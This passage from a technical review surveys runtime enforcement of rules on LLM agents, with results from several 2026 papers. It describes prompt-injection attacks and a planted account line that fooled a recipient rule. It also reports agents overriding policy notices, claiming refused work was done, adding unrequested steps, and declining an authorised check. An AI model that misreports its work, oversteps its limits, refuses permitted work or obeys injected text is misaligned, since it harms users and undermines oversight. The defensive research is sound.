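| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1 / 37.4 | 79.3 / 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100 / 53.3 | 100 / 35.8 |
| GPT-5, no guard | 91.9 / 71.0 | 71.3 / 38.0 |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100 / 73.6 | 100 / 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guard | 93.0 / 76.5 | 70.0 / 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100 / 80.5 | 100 / 43.5 |

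If the test measured obedience by the same rules that Agent-C enforced, the 100% result follows from the proofs. The completion rates are more informative. They rose for every model, by a lot for Qwen and by 1.5 to 4.8 points for the two commercial models, so refusals apparently steered the agents towards a permitted way of doing the job. The refusals didn't make the agents competent, however, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed every airline rule and still failed more than half of the tasks.

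The comparison with AgentSpec is less clear. AgentSpec did slightly better on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules for this test. A more thorough set might have caught more, since AgentSpec conditions can search the trace too.

In another 17 shop tasks, the customer tried to get something the rules forbid. One customer demanded a refund to his PayPal account for a purchase he had made by card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions, but still carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 tasks without a guard, compared with none with Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C's checks lengthened the average ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

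### ContrAgent separates the agent's duties from everyone else's

An agent may break a rule because something it relied on was wrong. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which expresses each rule as a contract. The contract's assumption $A$ describes what the environment must supply, and its guarantee $G$ describes what the agent must do when the environment does so. For a refund, the assumption could be that a policy service supplies a valid limit, and the guarantee could be that the agent refunds no more than that limit. If the service supplies an invalid limit, the operator learns that the service needs repair rather than the agent.

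A session satisfies the contract if $A \rightarrow G$ holds for its trace. Both parts are formulas in a temporal logic for finite traces, where $\mathsf{G}$ means "always", $\mathsf{F}$ "eventually" and $\mathsf{X}$ "at the next action". The case rule is $\mathsf{G}(\text{open} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{close})$. After each event, the enforcer works out what remains of the formula to satisfy, so a check doesn't become slower as the trace grows. Each contract then has one of three values:

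- Idle: the assumption has failed beyond repair.
- Fail: the assumption could still hold, and the agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair.
- Active: neither has happened, although the agent may still owe an action.

A contract stays active while its case is open. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent sends the agent a message listing everything it still has to do. The message can't force the agent to act, and if the agent doesn't do what is listed, the contract is recorded as failed. An operator can get more control by requiring a specific next action, for example $\mathsf{G}(\text{open} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\text{log})$. The enforcer then refuses every other action until the agent has logged the case, although the session can still end before it does.

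ContrAgent can also withhold a tool's result if the result breaks an assumption. Xiao and colleagues point out that this doesn't undo what the tool did. If the withheld result confirmed a refund, the agent doesn't know the refund went through, just as after a lost connection, and may pay it twice.

Duties can conflict in a way that simple refusals can't. Suppose one rule requires a call to the approval tool in every session and another forbids that tool. ContrAgent looks for a possible session that satisfies all the contracts at once:

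$$\bigwedge_i (A_i \land G_i).$$

If there isn't one, it finds the smallest groups of contracts that can't all hold at once, and reports a conflict when a group's assumptions could all be true at the same time.

As the paper describes it, this test can miss conflicts that arise only after a particular event. Suppose one rule requires the agent to log a case immediately after opening it, and another requires the agent to notify the customer at that same step. A session in which the agent never opens a case satisfies both rules, so the test finds no conflict. But once the agent opens a case, the enforcer would refuse every next action. An operator would want to test each trigger as well as all the rules together.

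The main live test used SOPBench, which gives an agent written procedures for seven kinds of organisation, such as a bank or a library. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| How the agent received the procedure | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% |
| In its instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judged each call | 24% | 98% |
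| ContrAgent enforced it | 90% | 98% |

The written instructions made the agent too cautious, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, it completed 18% of the permitted tasks. On the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, written instructions blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Completion with ContrAgent fell to 68% because the model was worse at doing the tasks.

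The same rules did worse in a replay of recorded runs, catching about 75% of the unsafe runs from 23 models and only 55% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the rules. Correcting the most important input to the checks raised the 75% by only 0.3 percentage points. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, whose open-source enforcer was the starting point for ContrAgent.

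An operator can also use the contracts to examine finished work. In 97–99% of the runs where Claude 3.7 reached the right final result on the customer service benchmark τ²-bench, it broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. This violation seems minor, but OpenAI's o4-mini often acted on a telecom account before looking up its data usage, and a score based only on the final result would not reveal either violation.

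### What recorded attacks leave out

Both systems used rules written for the benchmark at hand. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tried five general rules on recordings of earlier runs. The rules covered destructive actions, switching off protection, payments, sending data out, and changing a device or its settings. Each required an earlier approval. For a destructive action $a$, the rule is

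$$\square\,\forall a:\; \text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a),$$

where $\square$ means "always" and $\blacklozenge$ "at some earlier time". MonPoly, an existing program for checking such formulas, examined the recordings without running any agent.

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other text that an agent reads. The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%), and a rule fired before the last harmful call in 52% of the successful attacks. On STAC, where every call in an attack but the last looks harmless, the rules flagged 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%). But they flagged 36 of the 123 AgentDojo runs without an attack (29.3%).

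That is far too many false alarms for blocking actions automatically. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, the share of alarms that were justified would be

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.701}{0.01 \times 0.701 + 0.99 \times 0.293} \approx 2.4\%.$$

Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules only to select runs for human review.

Much of this is due to the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and says nothing more, so nobody can approve a later action, and none of the 6,899 runs contained an approval. The condition about earlier approval therefore always failed, and the rules flagged every action of a risky type, giving the same results as a simple list of risky words would have. On the banking tasks, they flagged 97% of the successful attacks but also 79% of the harmless runs, because the harmless tasks also involve paying bills.

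STAC has more conversation, but the user approved something before the harmful step in only 3 of its 483 recordings. None of the recordings from either benchmark contain times or a structured record of how the state changed, so they can't be used to test a rule that consent expires after 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to show that MonPoly would allow an export 12 hours after consent and flag the same export 48 hours after.

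The problem lies more in the attack benchmarks than in agents generally. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench conversations, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many a rule would catch. The researchers propose that future recordings include twelve fields, including the time, the recipient, an approval number and the state before and after each action.

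Better rules were possible where the recordings contained useful history. One rule flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Compared with flagging all payments, this rule reduced false alarms on GPT-4o's banking runs from 44% to 24%, but also lowered detection from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm rates are rough because there were only 25 harmless banking runs.

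This rule depends on where the data came from, which an attacker can fake. The experimenters added one line, formatted like an account entry, that named the attacker's account. The rule then accepted the recipient in 94% of the 403 banking runs it had previously flagged. They fixed the rule by making it accept a recipient only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then failed in every run, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who could alter the actual account records would still get through.

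Rules written for a specific benchmark did much better. Without any general knowledge of the attacks, ContrAgent cut the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models, and wrongly blocked 0.8% of useful work. However, its list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's model solutions, which operators don't have for real tasks. On R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records, the general rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records, while ContrAgent, with rules derived from R-Judge's own list of risks, flagged 87%. Comparisons between enforcers therefore need to account for where the rules came from. None of these replays can show how an agent would have continued after a refusal.

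### Other kinds of rules

In mandatory access control, an older approach from operating systems, a central authority sets what each program may access, and programs can't change those permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents. Its system, SEAgent, labels each agent, tool and database and records how information moves between them. In a smart home, a rule could block any path from a guest's message to the tool that opens the front door. SEAgent stopped every attack in the paper's tests, and agents using it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The design assumes that tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their permissions only when an attacker prompts them. No attacker was involved in the three database losses, but a rule restricting paths to a production database might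 still have stopped the agents.

Kekatos and colleagues describe Progent, an earlier system, as a language for rules about the current call, while Xiao and colleagues group it with systems that follow data and permissions through a whole run. GuardAgent, also an earlier system, generates the code for its checks from a knowledge base.

| System | Form of the rule | What the rule can use | Possible verdicts |
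|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Permissions for tools | The current call | Allow or refuse |
| GuardAgent | Generated program code | The current call | Allow or refuse |
| AgentSpec | Trigger, conditions, response | The planned action and the trace | Stop, ask the user, substitute an action, have the model reconsider |
| SEAgent | Labels and permitted paths | Where information has travelled | Allow, ask the user, block |
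| Agent-C | Logic about the order of calls | The trace and the state of the tools | Allow, or have the model write another call |
| ContrAgent | Assumption and guarantee | The trace, permissions, running totals, some data origins | Allow, block, redirect, pass to a person |
| MonPoly | Logic with data and time | A recorded trace | Report a violation |

The code for Agent-C, ContrAgent and Invariant Guardrails is public, so an operator doesn't have to build everything from scratch. Invariant Guardrails looks for patterns such as one call followed by another, but according to Xiao and colleagues, it doesn't check for conflicting rules. Anthropic's agent software has a setting that blocks particular tools, but that setting alone can't make a refund depend on an earlier verification.

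### What a guarantee covers

A proof about an enforcer applies to the rule as somebody wrote it. The τ-bench shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The Agent-C version of this condition is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\text{same\_method}(\textit{order}, \textit{payment}) \;\lor\; \text{contains}(\textit{payment}, \text{"gift\_card"}).$$

The second part checks only that the payment method has "gift_card" in its name, not that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The payment tool may check this itself, but Agent-C would report perfect compliance either way. Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop rules from the policy text, and Qwen3-8B scored exactly the same with these as with the handwritten ones. This is encouraging, but the matching scores can't rule out a gap that both sets of rules share.

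The guarantee also covers only actions that pass through the enforcer. A rule on a database tool would not have applied to the PocketOS agent's deletion request, which went straight to the cloud provider. The operator also has to block other routes, for example by restricting network access and keeping passwords out of the agent's reach. Harm can also occur without a forbidden call. This was the case for 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, such as those that put a false statement into the agent's answer to the user.

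Finally, the enforcer can only use the state it can read. The proofs for Agent-C assume that no other process changes the tools' data and that the data is consistent. In a real shop, an employee may refund the same order between the check and the payment. A conditional write can catch this change, but it can't catch a record that was already wrong, such as one where the agent itself had entered the wrong owner.

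## When does enforcing rules help, and when does it do harm?

An enforcer becomes part of the feedback loop it guards. When it blocks a refund, the agent reads a refusal instead of a confirmation and chooses its next action based on that. The enforcer also relies on records of past events, some of which the agent may have written.

Let $q_t$ be the enforcer's record at step $t$, $v_t$ its verdict on the action $a_t$, and $e_t$ the evidence it accepts about what happened next:

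$$v_t = E(q_t, a_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = V(q_t, e_t).$$

An agent that writes this evidence itself can give itself permission by mistake, as the agent that filed a new employee under "family" did. If a refund rule instead accepts only a receipt from the program that checks identities, the agent can change the record only by passing that check. The receipt proves that an action took place, but the action may still have been wrong.

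### One task state, used in four ways

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tests how much enforcement adds to simply informing the agent. The agent worked on a purchasing project with steps such as requesting quotes and ordering equipment. Each step was open, blocked by an unfinished step, done or cancelled. Over 44 messages, a scripted user asked for steps out of order and changed the plan once. The user also tried to induce mistakes by asking for blocked steps, bringing up finished steps again and asking about a cancelled one.

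To carry out a step, the agent had to write a line with the step's code and the work-order number from the latest request. A program recorded valid lines as receipts and ignored any other claim that the work was done. An episode succeeded only if the agent carried out every step it owed exactly once and did nothing else. The four versions differed in how the task state reached the agent:

- In the first, the agent had only the plan and the conversation.
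- In the second, a program added an accurate checklist to every message.
- In the third, a program worked out which step the user meant and added a directive, for example that the step was already done and the agent should not repeat it.
- In the fourth, the agent got the same directive, and an enforcer also refused any booking that the state ruled out.

The table gives the share of 128 episodes that succeeded with a ten-step plan. The models are Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.6-35B, with 235 and 35 billion parameters.

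| How the state reached the agent | 235B, no thinking | 235B, thinking | 35B, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directive | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Directive and enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Without thinking, the larger model handled 91% of the scored messages correctly from the conversation alone. But each episode had 16 scored messages, and one mistake failed the whole episode.

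With thinking, the gaps between neighbouring rows narrowed so much that none was statistically clear. On a 15-step plan with more dependencies, the thinking model succeeded in 63%, 88%, 95% and 93% of episodes, with enforcement succeeding in two fewer episodes than the directive. Thinking helped only because the plan stated that each step should happen once. In an earlier round without that sentence, and with a slightly different schedule of requests, the thinking model succeeded in 29% of episodes from the conversation alone, while enforcement still reached 94%.

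The scoring somewhat favours enforcement because it counted a booking even when the agent cited the new order number while declining the work. Under a more lenient count, the larger model's results without thinking are 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%, and the difference between the last two is no longer clear.

The 98% is also due more to the enforcer than to the agent. With the same enforcer, a simple program that tried to book every request and had no memory of the project succeeded in 99% of episodes.

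### The same request twice

In one episode, the user asked at message 15 for the delivery insurance certificate, and the agent obtained it. At message 20 the user asked the agent to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work-order number, but didn't ask the agent to obtain the certificate again. The right response was to confirm that the certificate was already there.

The agent booked the work again when it had only the conversation. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was already marked as done but still booked it again. With the directive, it cited the earlier order and booked nothing. In the fourth version it also cited the earlier order, so the enforcer had nothing to refuse, and the directive alone seems to have prevented the mistake. At message 37, the user reported a problem with the certificate and explicitly ordered a redo. A ban on all repeats would have blocked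 that legitimate request.

Zhang and colleagues then replayed 248 such moments with the larger model, changing one thing at a time.

| What the experimenters changed | Replies that booked the finished step again |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| Added an accurate checklist | 10% |
| Added the directive to the user's message | 1% |
| Added the directive to the system prompt | 9% |
| Rewrote the agent's earlier booking line as ordinary prose | 36% |
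| Deleted the agent's earlier reply | 79% |

In a separate pass with one reply per moment, the model repeated the work 52 times, and in 42 of those replies it never mentioned that the step was finished. It checked that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without checking whether anyone still needed the step.

The smaller model often failed differently. It wrote that the step was done and that it would book nothing, then wrote the booking line anyway. When it had to call a real tool instead of writing a line, it repeated finished work in only 2% of cases, so its low scores in the text version make the problem look worse than it is.

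Agents did worse when the directive was moved to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. In full episodes with enforcement, the larger model's success rate fell from 98% to 66%. On the 15-step plan, the smaller model's success rate fell from 97% to 26%. The enforcer still blocked the wrong bookings, but it could not make the agent carry out the steps it now missed.

### Why the agent's own ledger beat the checklist

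In another version, the agent kept its own ledger of finished, open and cancelled steps, and a program showed it the ledger with every message. Nobody verified the entries. The larger model succeeded in 70% of episodes with its own ledger and 55% with the accurate checklist. On the 15-step plan, the figures were 79% and 59%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model is constrained more by a status it has written than by one it has read. This fits the replayed moments, where the model repeated more work once its own booking line was gone. It also fits a comparison of two memory tools that added earlier material to the conversation. With the tool that returned past exchanges word for word, success rose from 38% to 67%. With Mem0, which returned summaries, it rose to 43%, an increase that could be chance. In 28 of the 66 cases where the agent with Mem0 repeated a step, the summary had named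 that step and its receipt number. A model influenced this strongly by its own earlier words will also tend to repeat its earlier errors, as in the running-total experiment.

This explanation is tentative, however. In 24 of the 26 cases where the agent with a ledger repeated a step, the ledger already listed that step as done. Under the more lenient count, the ledger's lead over the checklist shrinks to 81% against 79%, so part of the advantage may come from how the agent worded its refusals. An unverified ledger can also fill up with false entries, as can the memory stores that agents write for themselves.

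### When the enforcer's record is wrong

The enforcer succeeded in 98% of episodes because its record was almost always right. To test how much its success depended on that accuracy, the experimenters inserted random errors into the record during a 15-step plan. They marked unfinished steps as done, marked finished ones as unfinished, and removed dependencies between steps.

| Average number of errors inserted per episode | Successful episodes |
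|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
| 1.9 | 41% |
| 6.5 | 6% |

Failure depended heavily on the kind of error. In episodes with a single error, marking an unfinished step as done caused failure in 12 of 12 cases. Marking a finished step as unfinished caused failure in 7 of 14, and removing a dependency did so in none of 16. When a step is falsely marked as done, the agent obeys the directive and skips it. The enforcer then has nothing to refuse, so the error doesn't show up in its log of refusals.

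The program also kept receipts, a separate log of accepted bookings that the inserted errors did not touch. Zhang and colleagues calculated from the recorded episodes, without rerunning them, that rebuilding the list of finished steps from this log would have corrected 409 of the 417 decisions that the errors had changed. The other eight came from missing dependencies, which receipts don't record. An operator can likewise work out each step's status from receipts whenever the enforcer needs it, instead of storing a separate "done" mark that can be wrong.

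Some errors were there from the start, because the agent's own model had extracted the plan and its dependencies from the user's text. Over 1,280 episodes with enforcement, the larger model missed 68 steps it should have carried out. For 35 of them, the enforcer's record wrongly listed the step as blocked. A simple check would have flagged every episode where this happened by looking for missing codes, circular dependencies and cancelled steps that other steps still required. It would have flagged 56 episodes in total, and the operator could switch to directives without refusals in those episodes.

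### When the enforcer misreads the request

Enforcement also depends on correctly identifying which step the user means. A separate call to the language model matched each request to a step, and it was always right with the standard wordings. When a different model reworded the requests, the matching was still right about 98% of the time, but success with enforcement fell from 100% to 78% of 64 episodes, and success with directives alone fell from 92% to 58%. Each episode had 19 such requests, so even a 2% error rate caused many episodes to fail.

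Nearly all the errors came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matching call assigned to the wrong equipment step. The agent then received a directive stating as fact that the work was already done or blocked, and followed it. Agents that had only the conversation or the checklist did about as well as before, because they read the user's request directly.

PM-Bench, an existing test of whether agents remember to act at the right moment, depends even more on interpretation. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 short scenes with a list of tasks, each to be done when a certain cue appears. For example, it might have to return a book when it passes the library. One enforcer refused any choice unless a language model had judged that it was the right time for it. A second refused only tasks already done or cancelled. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over four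 runs of the same week.

| How the record reached the agent | 235B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| The agent's own ledger | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Record shown | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Enforcement of the model's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Enforcement of done and cancelled only | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The smaller model recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due. The first enforcer therefore refused about 22 choices per run, and about 17 of those choices were correct. With this model, the agent did better without that enforcer, and showing it the record worked at least as well as anything else. All the runs used a single simulated week, so the exact scores may not carry over to other scenarios.

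### When the agent often breaks clear rules

Enforcement did better on the airline tasks from τ²-bench. The airline's booking tool doesn't check the cancellation rules. The agent's model used the written policy to produce 16 rules that a program could check against the database. The larger model then attempted 50 tasks twice under each of four conditions.

| How the rules reached the agent | Tasks completed | Rule-breaking changes carried out |
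|---|---|---|
| In its instructions only | 39% | 26 |
| Also shown beside each booking | 52% | 4 |
| Overridable notice | 49% | 8 |
| Refusal | 54% | 0 |

With the overridable notice, the program rejected a forbidden call the first time and explained which rule it broke, but carried out the call if the agent sent it again unchanged. The agent overrode eight notices. In one case, the simulated customer claimed that a colleague had promised the cancellation, and the agent cancelled as a goodwill gesture.

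Refusal raised task completion by 15 percentage points over instructions alone, with a confidence interval from 4 to 26. The three stronger versions were too close in tasks completed to rank, but only refusal stopped every change that broke a rule.

The same enforcer made no clear difference to the smaller model, which completed 73.0% of its tasks without it and 75.5% with it. The reason lies in the kind of mistakes the two models made. A simple balance describes the effect of an enforcer on the completion rate:

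$$\Delta = c\,r - w.$$

Here $c$ is the share of tasks that would fail because of a violation the enforcer can catch, $r$ is the share of those tasks that the agent completes after a refusal, and $w$ is the share of tasks that fail because the enforcer blocked a correct action.

For the larger model, the rules applied to 24 of the 100 unguarded runs, and all 24 had failed, so refusals could add at most 24 points. If $w$ was close to zero and refusals account for the whole gain, the agent completed about 15 of those 24 tasks after a refusal, so $r$ was about 0.63. For the smaller model, the rules applied to only 7 of 200 runs, so $c$ was 3.5%. Most of that model's mistakes were ones that eligibility rules cannot catch, such as choosing the wrong flight in a change the policy allowed. On PM-Bench, the enforcer that relied on the model's judgement had a large $w$.

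### What agents do after a refusal

In the purchasing experiment, the agent learned of a refusal only with the next message, after it had replied to the user. On the 15-step plan, the enforcer refused 86 bookings by the smaller model, and 70 of the replies read as though the work was done. The success score did not reflect this because it counted only accepted bookings. A user who believed such a reply might cancel other arrangements or tell a supplier to go ahead, and the agent would later encounter the results. When the enforcer returned the refusal within the same turn, before the agent replied, none of 89 replies implied that the work was done, and the success rate hardly changed.

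A refusal can also lead to another attempt. In a version with real tools, the enforcer refused 63 calls by the smaller model over 29 turns, and the agent tried again in 22 of those turns. When asked for a blocked step, the agent also carried out the missing prerequisites, which nobody had requested, and then the step itself. Each call was permissible when the agent made it. With enforcement, 88% of 50 episodes succeeded, the same as with directives alone. When the enforcer also refused every step except the requested one, 96% succeeded.

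Telling the agent why a call failed may help. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LEANGUARD* on customer service tasks from τ²-bench, with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Their enforcer checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-verifiable proofs. One version reported only that the call had not gone through, while another named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

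| | No enforcer | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

When refusals included reasons, the agents repeated blocked calls less often and met the missing requirement more often. The difference in completed tasks between refusals with and without reasons could be due to chance. Many refused actions should never happen, so a low recovery rate isn't necessarily a failure.

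An enforcer could also propose a permitted call. Sankar and colleagues built a search that looks for a small correction to a refused call and proves that the rules allow the corrected call. It found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by wrong values, typically in a few milliseconds. Most corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only on recorded refusals, so we don't know how agents would use its suggestions.

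Telling a model why a call failed can have a downside. *KAIJU* (2026) argues that the model may adapt to the reason it reads, and some agents do reach the same end by another route. Other agents stop even when told that they may proceed. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents were asked to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying access to agents. Claude Code agents declined even when their instructions claimed that the owner had authorised the check. Declining is safer if that claim is false, but it leaves a legitimate job undone if the claim is true.

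Rules that are too broad do more harm than badly worded refusals do. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of attacks through direct instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and legitimate work was unaffected.

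### Between the check and the write

Even a correct verdict can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that could have changed since the agent read it. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), cites work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents. A web page can change after the agent plans a click and before it makes one.

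Lilienthal and Hong shortened the gap by combining the check and the action in one tool, so that the model no longer had to think between them. The average delay fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. If a record changes at random $\lambda$ times per second on average, the chance of a change during a gap of $w$ seconds is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda w}.$$

For a record that changes once an hour, the chance of a change during the gap is about 0.05% if the gap is 1.70 seconds and 0.002% if it is 0.07 seconds. If the agent first waits ten minutes for a manager's approval, the chance rises to about 15%, so human approval can widen the gap far more than a model's computation does. The formula assumes that changes happen at random, but an attacker can time a change to fall within the gap.

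A shorter gap is still a gap. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) states the stricter requirement that a successful check must stay protected until the action has used it. If the record is in a database, the enforcer can meet this requirement by checking inside the same transaction as the write. For a refund that a manager has approved, this could work as follows:

1. The program opens a transaction and locks the order, so that nobody else can change it.
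2. It reads the owner, the amount paid and any earlier refunds again.
3. It applies the rule to these fresh values.
4. It records the refund if the rule allows it, and otherwise cancels the transaction.
5. It commits the transaction, which releases the lock.

The second step shows whether an employee refunded the same order while the manager was deciding. The manager's decision and the model's thinking should come before the first step, because otherwise the lock could be held for minutes while everyone else waits.

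The operator also has to choose what to check. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes checking whether the data has changed from checking whether the rule still holds. Suppose the customer updates her phone number after the manager approves the refund. A program that requires unchanged data may refuse the payment, although the new number is irrelevant to it. A program that checks only the rule allows the payment, but it can miss a change that matters to the decision and doesn't appear in the rule, such as a corrected price that would have led the agent to propose a smaller refund.

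Locking one order isn't always enough. Suppose a customer may receive at most 100 euros in refunds a day and has received 40. Two agents each propose another 50 on different orders. Each program locks its own order, reads a total of 40 and finds that 90 is within the limit. Together the refunds bring the total to 140. Databases offer a stricter setting, called serializable, which allows only results that could have come from running the transactions one at a time. With that setting, the database detects the conflict and makes one of the two programs start again.

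An approval needs the same care as the data. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved. The proposed system stores each approval as a structured record and compares it with the pending action just before carrying out that action. In *LEANGUARD*, the agent can use an approval only once, for one action with specific values and one version of the data on which the permission depends. An approval for a refund of 40 euros therefore can't cover a refund of 80, or a second one of 40. Errors can still occur when software turns a conversation into an approval. In the tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

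A payment through an outside company can't be part of the shop's database transaction. *Cordon* (2026) holds such actions back until all checks have passed, but after releasing them it can only record them or compensate for them. *LEANGUARD* records a reservation before it sends a call that may be made only once, and keeps the reservation if the result is unknown. If the confirmation of a 40-euro refund is lost, the agent can't just send another. If the first refund failed, the customer has to wait until somebody gets a receipt from the payment company or establishes that no money moved.
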